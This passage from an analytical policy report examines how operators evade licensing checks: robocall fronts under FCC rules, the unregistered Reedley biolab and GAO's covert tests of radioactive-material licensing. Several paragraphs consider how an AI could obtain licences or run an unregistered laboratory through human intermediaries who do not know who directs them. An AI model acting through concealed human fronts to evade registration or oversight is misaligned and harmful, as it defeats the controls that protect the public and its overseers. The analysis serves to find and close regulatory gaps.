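The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US telephone carriers, and its registration rules matter mainly because of robocalls, which play a recorded message to whoever answers. Robocalls are cheap to make in huge numbers, and many are illegal. The caller needs a telephone company willing to put the calls on the network, and one way to secure this is to set up a company of their own.

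### What a carrier has to file

In April 2021, the FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list of companies. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies on the list, so a company removed from it cannot call American telephones unless it finds a way around the rule. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings.

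A company first gets an FCC registration number by giving its name, address, taxpayer number and a contact person. In the database, it lists the business names it has used and names one person responsible for dealing with robocall problems. It describes its measures against illegal robocalls and promises to answer within 24 hours when investigators ask where a suspicious call came from. It also states whether it uses STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which telephone companies digitally sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. An officer must declare under penalty of perjury that all this is true.

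The FCC does not assess the officer before the company can start sending calls, so this is not a fit-and-proper test. The threat of a perjury charge may deter an officer who has read the form, but in July 2026 the FCC was still asking how often outside consultants complete filings and whether some also sign the declaration.

The original rules were looser still. Companies that only passed calls between other carriers did not have to file, and a company that claimed to have STIR/SHAKEN fully in place did not have to describe any other measures. Many of these claims look doubtful. By July 2026, 6,689 filings claimed full or partial use of STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 companies were on the list of those authorised to sign calls. Anyone could have found this gap by comparing the two public lists. Related companies may share credentials, which could innocently explain part of the gap, and the FCC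 has asked whether they do.

### Foreign owners get a closer look

The government examines ownership much more carefully when a foreigner wants to own an American carrier. A company needs specific authorisation to provide traditional telephone service between the United States and other countries, and it must disclose anyone who owns 10% or more of it. If any of these owners is foreign, the FCC normally sends the application to a committee called Team Telecom. The Attorney General chairs it, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security are the other members. The committee has 120 days for a first review and another 90 if it still has concerns. It can advise the FCC to refuse the application or impose conditions.

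This review can take years. The FCC refused China Mobile's American subsidiary in 2019, eight years after it applied. But the agencies at least ask who could give the company orders.

However, they focus on national security, and a robocaller can easily avoid them. Internet telephone companies generally don't need this authorisation, and a foreign company can file in the database directly. The FCC also suspects that some foreign companies set up a token American office, sometimes only a shared address or a rented server, to pass as domestic.

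### Sumco Panama: two banned men and ten companies

Between January and March 2021, a group of companies made about 5.2 billion robocalls to some 550 million telephone numbers. The recordings claimed to be about the recipient's car warranty, but the companies were looking for customers for firms that sold vehicle service contracts. Those firms paid them for each interested person. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2022) describes the operation as the largest robocall scheme the agency had ever investigated.

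The FCC concluded that Roy Cox, Aaron Jones and Jones's wife, Stacey Yim, ran the operation. Federal court orders had permanently banned Cox from telemarketing in 2013 and Jones in 2017. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023) quotes the bans, which also covered working through other people or companies. Jones was also barred from owning a share in a telemarketing business. However, nobody was checking new telephone companies for fronts.

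Other people's names appeared on most of the paperwork. Mobi Telecom, which transmitted nearly all of the group's traffic, named Davinder Singh as its chief executive. Maria Alejandra Gonzalez held senior posts at two of the companies and signed contracts for a third. The FCC calls both "straw directors" and found no sign that they had a significant continuing role. Five other people, whom the FCC describes as apparently Cox's close friends or personal assistants, had a larger role. They managed the call centres, opened bank accounts and moved money.

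Cox said in a deposition that one of them had answered his Craigslist advertisement for a bilingual assistant, another had been his estate agent, and he had met a third on a dating app. He apparently needed no intermediary like the Estonian agencies or Oklahoma law firms to supply people, because he already knew enough of them.

He also said he had sold his 90% stake in Virtual Telecom, one of the companies that made the calls, to two of these associates for one dollar in 2017. According to Cox, the associate who had answered his advertisement later founded Sumco Panama with another woman. If this was true, he was no longer a legal owner. But the one-dollar price suggests that he didn't expect to lose much by selling, and he kept receiving money from several of the companies.

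### How investigators connected them

The payments are the strongest evidence. From 2019, the only transactions in the three organisers' bank accounts involved these associates or the companies that moved the group's money. Tech Direct, which paid many of the group's bills, sent more than $1.5 million to Yim's company, Posting Express, between July 2019 and May 2020.

The companies were also careless about keeping their accounts separate. In November 2020, Virtual Telecom sent $12,000 to a supplier called Talkie Communications, which credited it to Mobi Telecom. One PayPal account listed email addresses for Mobi and two of the other companies. Six internet addresses from Sumco Panama's server account matched software that Tech Direct had bought to answer calls from consumers. The software supplier addressed some of its invoices to "Mike Jones". The FCC served papers on four of the companies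 through the same law firm, although many honest businesses also share an agent.

Almost none of this was in the FCC's registration records, so investigators had to subpoena banks and suppliers. They also relied on tracebacks, in which an industry group follows a suspicious call back through each network until it reaches the source or a company that won't respond. Sumco Panama and Virtual Telecom appeared in 67 tracebacks in early 2021 and responded to none of them.

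Mobi Telecom was better at looking respectable. It got into the Robocall Mitigation Database and certified that it had measures in place against robocalls. The database opened too late to stop the calls of early 2021, but it then accepted the company that had transmitted most of them. (The FCC contradicts itself on whether Mobi answered its own tracebacks.)

The companies did not contest the FCC's findings, so the FCC never had to defend them against the companies' own version of events. Cox's testimony leaves some doubt about how closely he directed the daily work, but much less about where the money went.

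### New companies and slow enforcement

The group changed its companies faster than the authorities could act against them:

| Date | The companies | The authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Sumco Panama and Virtual Telecom appear in tracebacks | |
| October 2020 | Geist Telecom is formed and soon supplies telephone numbers | |
| January 2021 | Fugle Telecom is formed | |
| February 2021 | | Ohio's attorney general alerts the FCC |
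| April 2021 | Fugle appears in tracebacks; Davis Telecom dissolves | |
| December 2021 | Geist dissolves | |
| July 2022 | | The FCC allows carriers to block the group's calls, then orders them to; Ohio sues |
| December 2022 | | The FCC proposes a fine |
| August 2023 | | The FCC imposes the fine |

Fugle's first traceback came exactly three months after the company was formed, and it soon became the company that tracebacks identified most often. It probably began calling before that first traceback, since a call has to attract suspicion before anyone traces it. The FCC took its first public action 17 months after Ohio's warning. At Fugle's pace, the group could have started using five new companies, one after another, in that time.

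When the FCC did act, it sent warning letters to eight companies, including Geist, which had dissolved seven months earlier. None of them replied.

The blocking worked much better than the letters. On 7 July 2022 the FCC told carriers that they could stop carrying the group's traffic. The monitoring service YouMail estimated that car warranty robocalls had fallen by about 80% by 20 July, the day before the FCC made blocking compulsory. The FCC later put the drop at 99%, a figure its chairwoman attributed to another monitoring service, Robokiller. Ohio's lawsuit, also filed on 7 July, may have frightened the organisers into stopping, so the blocking may not explain the whole drop. The FCC had told carriers to block calls made by the group or on its behalf, so a new company name would not in itself have restored the group's access.

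The fine has been much less effective. The FCC checked a sample of 33,333 calls, charged $4,500 for each, and doubled the total to $299,997,000 because of the harm and the earlier bans. It fined the ten companies jointly, not Cox and Jones personally, and at least two of the ten no longer existed. The companies had neither paid nor replied by the time the FCC confirmed the fine. The FCC cannot sue to collect its own penalties and depends on the Justice Department to do it. Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine* reports that the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, asked Congress to change this.

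Something similar happened with Illum Telecommunication, One Eye and One Owl Telecom, which the FCC considered closely related although their names and executives changed. The FCC sent a warning letter to Illum in October 2021 and another to One Eye in February 2023, then ordered carriers to block One Eye in May 2023. By August it was writing to One Owl, so the order had gained it about three months at most before it had to act against the next company. The letters show only when the FCC acted against each company. One Owl must have been in business before August, and may have existed before the order against One Eye.

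### Higher penalties and mass removals

The FCC proposed stricter rules for its Robocall Mitigation Database in August 2024 and released the final version on 8 January 2025, according to *FCC Strengthens RMD Filing Requirements and Enforcement Capability* (2025). The rules set a base penalty of $10,000 for false information and $1,000 for failing to report a change within ten business days. Companies must also confirm their details by 1 March each year and pay $100 with each initial and annual filing, according to Orrick's *FCC finalizes rule strengthening Robocall Mitigation Database filing requirements* (2026). The FCC says a violation continues until the company corrects it, so the total penalty can grow.

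Most of these rules took effect only on 5 February 2026, almost 13 months after their release. Even then, the fee still needed approval from the government's budget office, according to National Law Review's *Annual Robocall Mitigation Database Recertifications Deadline Upcoming* (2026). The FCC also created a way to report defective filings, which it announced in *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces OMB Approval and Effective Dates* (2026).

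These amounts would not have deterred the Sumco group. The base penalty for a false filing is less than 1% of what Tech Direct sent to Yim's company in under a year, and the group ignored a fine 30,000 times as large as that penalty. The annual confirmation is more useful, because a forgotten or abandoned company loses its registration unless its officer signs again.

The FCC has also begun to remove companies from the database in large numbers. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 that had not fixed defective filings after repeated warnings and had apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators (FCC, 2025). Less than three weeks later, it removed more than 1,200 others for inaccurate filings (FCC, 2025). Together they made up about 13.7% of the filings in the database, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025).

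Removals since then have been much smaller. In September 2026 the FCC removed 14 companies that had failed to correct their filings or explain themselves, according to Sandberg (2026), in *FCC CRACKDOWN ON ILLEGAL ROBOCALLERS!* In October it banned Mexico IP Phone for what D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*, calls deceptive and illegal methods. In November it removed eight more companies for ignoring traceback requests. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, puts the total since January 2025 at more than 1,400, nearly all of which must date from those two days in August 2025.

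As in Estonia, mass cancellation mainly tests paperwork, and a front with a competent lawyer can pass that test. TransNexus's percentage implies that the database held about 10,000 filings before the August removals. Eleven months later it held more than 11,000. Some removed operators may have returned under new names, but the increase doesn't prove it, because removed companies can return openly once they comply, and the FCC reminded mobile resellers in February 2026 that they had to file too.

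### What removal costs an operator

Removal is disastrous for an honest company, because other carriers must block its calls within two days and its customers will leave. But an operator who expects to lose companies can prepare the next one in advance, as the Sumco group did when it formed Fugle before the FCC had heard from Ohio. He then loses only the old company's name, some telephone numbers and any trust it had built with its suppliers.

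The form does little to stop a barred operator from returning under a new name. Each company must certify that the FCC has not removed its earlier filings or barred it from filing. A new company can truthfully certify this, and it has no former names to list. If its officers are also new, a search for the removed company's officers will not find it.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to close some of these gaps. It would explicitly require parents, subsidiaries and affiliates that carry calls to each file, so that they could not hide their connections, and it would define who counts as a company's "principals". *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) also describes stronger screening of applicants. Other parts of the proposal cover audits and keeping removed companies out. These changes would help against an operator who reuses the same officers, but they would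 not have found Cox, because his associates could have left his name off the new filings too.

New ownership disclosures have a similar limit. Internet telephone companies that obtained permission before August 2024 to get numbers directly must now report their owners, although one part of the rule still has no compliance date, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Hands VoIP Providers Tools to Stomp Out Robocalls*. A company that buys its numbers from another company doesn't need this permission. Mobi Telecom bought its numbers this way from G4 Telecom, using Geist's name.

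G4 knew more about these companies than the FCC did. Its staff used the names Mobi and Geist interchangeably, and Talkie was taking payment from one company for another's account. Suppliers see who pays, who writes the emails and which computers connect while the calls are still going out. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers collect and verify detailed information about the companies that send them calls, monitor the traffic and cut off likely sources of illegal calls.

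This is the most promising of the reforms because it puts a control check where the evidence already is. But carriers earn money from the calls they would have to refuse, so the FCC would need to penalise those that ignore the evidence. It should at least find them easier to punish than Fugle or Geist, since an established carrier can't abandon its customers and equipment every three months.

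## Biological laboratories: cleared officials and the unregistered laboratory in Reedley

The FBI runs a background check on everyone in the United States who wants to work with the most dangerous pathogens, which is far more than the FCC requires of a telephone carrier's officers. But the check starts only when a laboratory registers. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a farming town in California, found an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse full of freezers and laboratory mice. Its operators had apparently never applied to register it, so they didn't need a front who could pass the FBI's check.

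### Who needs clearance

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates "select agents and toxins", the pathogens and poisons on a government list of those that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture. Any university, company or public body must register before keeping, using or transferring anything on the list.

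Each registered organisation has one responsible official at a time, who can act on its behalf and must make sure it follows the regulations. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official User Manual*, this person must know the rules well enough to do that and pass an FBI security risk assessment. An approved alternate takes over when the official is away.

The FBI also assesses the alternates, everyone who asks for access to listed material, and private organisations, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. Anyone who owns or controls a private laboratory must fill in the same form as its scientists and submit fingerprints. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may give access only to people with a legitimate need to handle the material, and must resubmit their names at least every five years. Staff whose duties never bring them within reach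 of the material don't need clearance, but the program's *FAQ* advises that someone with clearance escort them.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* defines the assessment as an electronic records check. According to an FBI overview, analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases for matches with a list of legal bars. These include a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, being a fugitive from justice, and being in the country unlawfully. The check is narrower than a fit-and-proper test because the analysts do not judge competence or finances.

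One of the bars covers people who act under the direction of a terrorist organisation, or of a government that the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism. A database search could reveal this only if someone had already discovered and recorded the connection. A scientist with a clean record who secretly took orders from anyone else would not match any of the bars, although a person who secretly controlled a private laboratory would also need an assessment.

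### Few refusals and frequent inspections

At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were on the register and 8,902 people had clearance, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year. The program granted 4,210 approvals during the year and refused 18 people, compared with 17 the year before. The most common reason for refusal in 2024 was being in the country unlawfully, which applied to seven people.

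Refusals therefore made up about 0.4% of decisions in 2024. The figure is approximate because the approvals include renewals and people cleared to work at more than one place. As with British senior managers, a low refusal rate is weak evidence about how accurate the check is, especially since few laboratories would put forward someone they knew the FBI would bar.

The inspections are more impressive. The program carried out 196 in 2024, or about 85 per hundred registered organisations, compared with about six per hundred businesses that HMRC supervised. A front could pass the records check but would then have to act as the responsible official in front of inspectors who might return every year or so. The program also has few new applicants to examine. Only three organisations applied in 2024, when 12 older applications were still pending.

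Inspectors did not suspend or revoke any registration that year, although they told the FBI about 14 matters that might need investigation. The program reports that, since it began in 2003, work with listed material in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness among the general public. This is a good record, but it covers only registered laboratories.

### The people behind the warehouse

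The company in the Reedley warehouse started in nearby Fresno as Universal Meditech, which sold COVID-19 tests, and later used the name Prestige Biotech. A committee of the House of Representatives that investigates matters involving China's Communist Party looked into the case in 2023. It named Xiuqin Yao and Zhaoyan Wang as the executives of the two companies, in a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet.

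Yao dealt with the city by email. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, she wrote that she was in China and could not come because of a visa backlog. She was concerned about the mice, which she said were worth up to a million dollars. Officials repeatedly asked her for the company's licences, but she never produced any.

Prosecutors told a jury that the man in charge was Jia Bei Zhu, who had founded Universal Meditech with Wang, his romantic partner. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, summarises evidence that Zhu had been an executive of a Canadian company that got into trouble with Canada's medical regulator for similar misconduct, and that he then entered the United States unlawfully. The House committee adds that he was wanted in Canada, where a judge had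 ordered his arrest for contempt after he failed to appear in court following a $330 million judgment.

In the United States Zhu called himself David He. The House Select Committee on the CCP says he used the alias to set up a network of companies with the same Chinese board members and had an accountant incorporate them. In May 2023 he met investigators from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. He told them that he was Qiang "David" He, that he had recently arrived from China and applied for asylum, and that he knew nothing about the companies' background. The jury later convicted him of lying to the FDA.

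Unlike Cox, who left the signing to his associates, Zhu used a false name as well as other people's names, so he could be on the premises and talk to officials without admitting who he was. It is less clear whether Yao was a nominee. Her emails suggest that she knew something about the business, but somebody else could have told her what to write.

Prosecutors said Zhu hired inexperienced people who would not ask questions, including mobile phone salespeople, supermarket workers and stay-at-home parents. Some came through the Fresno County Economic Development Corporation, a public organisation that finds jobs for unskilled workers and subsidises their employers. Several testified that they knew their claims to customers were false, but they were afraid of Zhu and of losing their jobs. They were probably less aware of the missing laboratory licences, since few people in their previous jobs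 would have had reason to know about such licences.

### What each agency was looking for

A court, like the job agency, came across the company before Reedley did. In mid-2022 a customer sued Universal Meditech and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its Fresno premises. The inspection revealed an unsanitary warehouse where the tests could not have been made, with laboratory animals and pathogens stored in unsuitable containers. According to prosecutors, Zhu moved the business to Reedley and changed its name to escape the lawsuit. The House committee attributes the move to a fire and a threat of eviction, though both accounts may be true.

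Jesalyn Harper, Reedley's code enforcement officer, found the new premises in December 2022. She saw a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a building that had supposedly been empty for more than ten years. She knocked, and the people inside let her in. Three women in lab coats appeared to be packing goods for shipment. Harper reported what she had seen to Fresno County and the FBI.

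About two months later, according to local officials, the FBI told Harper that it had closed its investigation because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction. When Harper went back with a small group, the two people inside soon left, and one would not give his name. Padlocks now blocked access to most of the building. On 16 March 2023 officials entered with a warrant. They later found that neither the property nor the companies were on the list of licensed laboratories, and that the state had no record of them as medical waste producers.

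The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents among the samples. The House committee says the CDC found no evidence of anything on the select agent list. If the CDC was right, the Select Agent Program did not apply to the warehouse, and nobody there needed FBI clearance. Someone could therefore keep thousands of vials of biological material without coming under the country's strictest laboratory checks, which is a larger gap than a failure to enforce a personnel rule.

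It is hard to be sure that the CDC was right. In remarks published by the office of Congressman Jim Costa, who represents Reedley, Harper said the CDC refused the city's request to identify unlabelled frozen samples. The committee also says the CDC overlooked a freezer labelled with the name of a listed virus. The label doesn't prove that the freezer held the virus, but no one can rule out listed agents without testing the samples. The CDC disputed the committee's report and said it had no authority to investigate or seize samples on its own, according to Newsweek (2023). The committee replied that a court order had given the CDC that authority.

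Each official body looked for breaches of the rules it enforced. The FBI looked for weapons, the CDC for listed agents, and the court for evidence about defective tests. None of these inquiries required anybody to find out who controlled the company or whether it should have had a licence. Harper's authority came from the building code, which was enough to let her enter the building.

### A conviction for fraud

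Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023. On 5 May 2026 a jury found him guilty on all 12 counts: nine of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of making a false statement to the FDA. He had imported more than a million faulty COVID-19 tests from China and sold them as American-made and authorised by the FDA. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) reports sales of $3.8 million.

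Several headlines wrongly describe him as convicted of running an illegal laboratory. None of the charges concerned the biological material, as Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, points out in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). Prosecutors say the FDA, the CDC and the FBI concluded that the animals and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make the tests and posed no risk to humans. The House committee had called the risk unknowable in 2023. The agencies' explanation of what the material was for is plausible, because the company did sell tests. Their assurance about the risk is less convincing if Harper is right that the CDC left samples unidentified.

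The verdict may not be final, because Zhu's lawyers have asked for a new trial. The court has twice postponed the sentencing. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives 16 November as the date for the new-trial request and 14 December for the sentencing. Each fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Wang, who they say fled to China shortly before Zhu's arrest. She has not entered a plea, and the charges against her remain allegations.

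### A locked garage in Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026, police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas that Zhu allegedly owned. Three weeks earlier, a cleaner had told the FBI that the garage was normally locked and smelled like a hospital. She said she and a colleague had become seriously ill after going inside in April 2025, according to KTNV's *Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage*. Nobody has established that the contents of the garage made them ill.

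KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that county records list the owner as David Destiny Discovery, LLC, and that Nevada's company register links that company to David He, Zhu's alias. A routine search of the register would therefore have shown an apparently ordinary person behind the company.

Police say the house's manager, Ori Solomon, worked for Zhu, who called him from jail about 467 times in a year. KTNV's *Who is Ori Solomon* reports that the FBI was not aware of Solomon having any training in biology. Investigators said much of what they found was consistent with the material in Reedley, although tests were still under way in February.

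Solomon faced federal charges for possessing guns, which his visa did not allow. KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* reports that these charges had been dismissed by May, though prosecutors can bring them again. He still faced a state charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste. That charge concerns an acid, so a conviction would not establish whether the garage was a working laboratory or only a storage space.

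Zhu's lawyer told ABC30 that his client had been in custody for three years and had nothing to do with a laboratory in Las Vegas. Zhu could not have worked in the garage himself while in custody, but he could have owned material that somebody put there before his arrest or given instructions by telephone, though neither has been proved.

According to police records, Zhu and his associates had once tried and failed to license a medical laboratory elsewhere in Las Vegas. Investigators believe that some of its contents may have ended up in the house. If so, the applicants kept the material even though they did not get the licence. A licensing authority could reduce this risk by asking unsuccessful applicants what they already have on the premises and inspecting the site.

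### Using a front or going without a licence

A check on named people covers only people who apply for a licence. Someone who never applies may still deal with suppliers, landlords, inspectors and neighbours, but they are usually looking for other things and may not know that the business needs a licence. In both cities, the tip came from someone whose job did not involve pathogens.

Operating without a licence is attractive when nobody checks for one. A telephone company missing from the FCC's list has trouble getting its calls through, and a bank without a licence would struggle to find other banks to handle its payments. Zhu's customers were buying tests and had no reason to ask about a laboratory licence. They cared whether the FDA had authorised the tests, and he lied to them about that.

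An operator without a licence avoids the cost of finding a front with a clean record and does not have to put lies on an application form. The disadvantage is that any curious official can expose the whole business. If the warehouse had been a registered laboratory with a competent front in charge, he could have shown Harper a certificate in December 2022, and she might have written up the hose and left. (Undercover investigators have tested the opposite approach, in which a sham company does apply, on licences for radioactive materials.)

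An AI that did not apply for registration would not need a human to pass the FBI's assessment, but it would still need people to rent the building, receive deliveries and feed the animals. They would be easier to find than a responsible official, because nobody would check their records and they would not have to know who was giving the orders. Zhu's employees at least knew the man they worked for, though some did not know his real name.

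Physical evidence gives some protection against hidden laboratories. BCCI could hide its side agreements in an office abroad, but a laboratory with more than 30 freezers and about a thousand mice needs power and water, and it smells. Even so, both discoveries came late. The cleaner contacted the FBI nine months after she says she fell ill. In Fresno, the customer's inspection revealed animals and pathogens months before Harper saw the hose, but the company was still able to move them to another town.

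### Proposals to find unregistered laboratories

The House committee published its report in November 2023 and called for federal agencies to coordinate better, according to KVPR (2023). It argued that the United States lacked effective safeguards and tripwires for research on pathogens. Its chairman said nobody knew how many other secret laboratories there were, which is true but is not evidence that there are many.

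In August 2024, *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) set out options for Congress, including keeping the current system and waiting to see how agencies applied a new federal policy on risky research. That policy mainly covers federally funded research, and a company that sells imported tests does not need a research grant, so waiting would probably have done little about another case like Reedley.

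ABC30's *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that Costa, his fellow Californian congressman David Valadao and others introduced a bill in 2025 to strengthen federal oversight of high-containment laboratories. The gap was still open after the verdict, more than three years after Harper's visit, and Valadao was still urging Congress to advance the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

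An operator like Zhu could ignore a law requiring every private laboratory to register, just as he could ignore the Select Agent Program. But with such a law, an officer such as Harper who came across an unregistered laboratory could look up the address and know at once that something was wrong, without having to recognise what was in the vials. Prosecutors could also charge the operator with failing to register, instead of relying on fraud in some other part of the business.

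The register would be much more useful if suppliers had to consult it before selling biological samples or specially bred laboratory animals. As with the FCC's proposal for carriers, the checks would be done by people who already deal with the business. The list of products that require a check would have to be short, since schools, breweries and hospitals also buy freezers and centrifuges. It would also be harder to hold foreign suppliers to the rule.

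Better coordination would cost less than a new register and could begin without one. Harper recognised a problem on her first visit but had to take it to the county, the state and the FBI before she could return with a warrant three months later. A single federal office might have shortened that delay if it had been required to answer reports from local officials and keep each case open until somebody had identified the owner and the samples. It could also have compared the names in Reedley with the court records from Fresno, where the same company had already let inspectors see much of what Harper later found.

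## Undercover tests of licensing bodies and company formation agents

Nobody knows how many unregistered laboratories like the one in Reedley are still operating, or how many licensed businesses have a front in a named role. Counting known frauds doesn't answer either question, because it misses the undiscovered ones. Undercover tests provide better evidence, because the testers submit applications they know to be false and count how many the checks stop.

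### The missing frauds

A check's detection rate is the share of false applications it catches. As with refusals of British senior managers, the rate can't be worked out from the number caught without knowing the number missed. A regulator that has exposed 20 straw owners may have caught 20 out of 25 (80%) or 20 out of 2,000 (1%). More cases wouldn't settle this, because if the regulator exposes 40 the following year, it may have become better at finding straw owners or there may be twice as many to find.

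Exposed frauds also tend to be the careless ones. Oklahoma's investigators noticed Stacy's clients because more than 100 licences listed the same empty field. A straw owner with one licence and a proper farm would have been much harder to notice. Studying only the known cases therefore makes fronts seem clumsier than they are. Findley, Nielson and Sharman make this point in *Global Shell Games* about crimes committed through shell companies, which have no real business of their own. The cases that reach the police or the press are unrepresentative simply because they have become public.

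Estonia re-examined its licence holders, which was better than waiting for fronts to be exposed, but a director who passed again could still have been a front. In a covert test, the testers know in advance whether an application should be refused, just as a bank that planted mistakes among an AI's recommendations would know which ones a manager should catch. The results apply only to applications like the ones submitted, and testers usually have less money and patience than a serious criminal.

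### Three tests of radioactive material controls

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run three covert tests of the controls on radioactive materials. Hospitals, builders and oil companies use these materials, but a terrorist could spread them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues licences for these materials in some states, and state agencies issue them in the rest.

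| Report | Whom GAO tested | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Licensing bodies | 2 applications | One licence issued; one application withdrawn when the state announced a visit |
| 2016 | Licensing bodies | 3 applications | Two failed after site visits; one licence issued at the end of a visit |
| 2022 | Sellers | 3 attempted purchases | Two American sellers shipped the material; a foreign seller discovered the forged licence |

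*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the earliest test. GAO's investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and sent almost identical applications to the NRC and a state agency in February 2007. Using invented names, one investigator posed as the president and another as the radiation safety officer, the named person responsible for handling radioactive material safely.

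An NRC examiner phoned nine days later and asked for some corrections. One was a promise to return the equipment to the company's office between jobs, which the investigators faxed even though the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied. The NRC's guidance suggested 12 checks on new applicants, such as an internet search and a call to the state's company register. Examiners could skip these if they saw no reason for suspicion, so the checks were nearly useless against an applicant who had filled in the form sensibly.

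The state examiner also telephoned and said she would inspect the office and storage facilities before granting a licence. That state had long required its examiners to visit new applicants and interview their managers, especially the radiation safety officer. The planned visit led GAO to withdraw the application, although a criminal might have rented an office and carried on.

The NRC suspended this kind of licensing when GAO told it the results. NRC (2007) then announced that it would visit every new applicant or require them to come in and prove they were genuine. In 2008 it also dropped its "good faith presumption", under which officials assumed applicants were honest, and gave officials a 14-point checklist for visits.

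GAO used three new companies to test whether this had worked. It rented an empty unit for each company and deliberately did nothing to make it look like a business (*Nuclear Security*, 2016), so an attentive visitor should have refused all three.

Two regulators found problems with GAO's undercover licence applications. Officials from one asked detailed questions about the company's business and past experience, which the investigators struggled to answer, and asked to see a state business licence that did not exist. The next day they said they couldn't verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which GAO had made up. The other regulator noticed that the building drawings were wrong and asked how the company would get the material to its truck, since the unit had no garage door. It wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business."

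At the remaining company, the official accepted promises about staff, safety procedures and secure storage, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. This regulator's application form was longer and more detailed than the others'. The NRC had rated the regulator satisfactory in every area at its latest review, while one of the regulators that refused had recently been under special supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. A detailed form can make officials less careful if they assume that a fully completed form is accurate.

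### How much a site visit helps

Across the 2007 and 2016 tests, a regulator visited or announced a visit in four cases, and three of those applications failed. The only application that faced no visit succeeded. This suggests that visits have a detection rate of 75%, but with only four attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. GAO didn't pick the regulators at random, and in 2007 it chose two states near Washington for convenience. The tests prove that an invented company could get a licence and give good reason to think that visits help, but they can't be used to estimate how often such companies succeed nationally.

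We learn even less from these tests about hidden controllers, because the visiting officials mostly checked whether there was a business. GAO's companies had no equipment, trading history or real radiation safety officer. If a hidden controller had fitted out the building and hired a qualified officer, the officials would have had little reason to refuse a licence.

A visit would still make it harder for an AI to get a licence. The investigators got their 2007 licence by post, telephone and fax, and rarely had to leave their desks except to handle the mail and train as a radiation safety officer. A system that could write letters and talk on the telephone could have done most of that work. For a visit from the state's examiner, it would have needed a human who could answer her questions about storage and safety.

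The NRC responded to the 2016 test with more training and asked regulators to review their own visits. In 2019 it issued new guidance that requires an in-person visit to every unknown applicant and includes questions about security. GAO considers this enough to meet its recommendation on visits, but it has not published another covert test of the licensing bodies, so we don't know whether officials now check applicants more carefully.

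### The sellers who did not call the regulator

In both tests, GAO also altered the genuine licence and got suppliers to agree to sell more material than the regulator had approved. It did not complete the purchases. In 2007 one supplier told the investigators that it never checked with the NRC whether a customer's licence was accurate.

In its next test, GAO set up shell companies and gave sellers forged licences instead of applying for real ones. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials* (2022) reports that there were five shell companies. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers took payment and shipped the material. The investigators refused the parcels on delivery, so the shipper returned them.

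A foreign seller called the state agency named on the licence. The agency realised the licence was false and alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO. No American rule required the seller to call, and it lost a sale by doing so. Sellers must verify a licence with the regulator before they supply the most dangerous quantities, but for the smaller quantities in GAO's test, a copy of the licence was enough.

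The remedy is obvious and inexpensive, but the NRC still hasn't adopted it. It reminded sellers of the existing rules in 2022 and drafted a rule that would have made them verify these licences too and tightened the checks on whether applicants were genuine. The commissioners split two to two in March 2024, and the NRC dropped the rule the next month, according to Federal Register (2024). A similar tie in 2009 had blocked a proposal to track the same materials. GAO found no further action on verification by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on security features for its licences, and it expects to finish testing those features in early 2027.

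The NRC and GAO disagree about how much harm such a bomb could do. In 2007 the NRC compared the radiation from the sort of bomb GAO had described to that from a CAT scan. When the NRC decides on security measures, it counts only prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up, which could run to billions of dollars. GAO's approach seems better, because even a bomb whose radiation killed nobody could leave part of a city unusable. Under either approach, a seller should not be allowed to rely on a document from its customer when the regulator could confirm the licence by telephone.

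### Thousands of emails to company formation agents

GAO's tests were realistic but tiny. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman ran a larger but less realistic experiment on company formation agents, the firms that set up companies for customers and often supply directors too. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries and got their results without having to complete a purchase.

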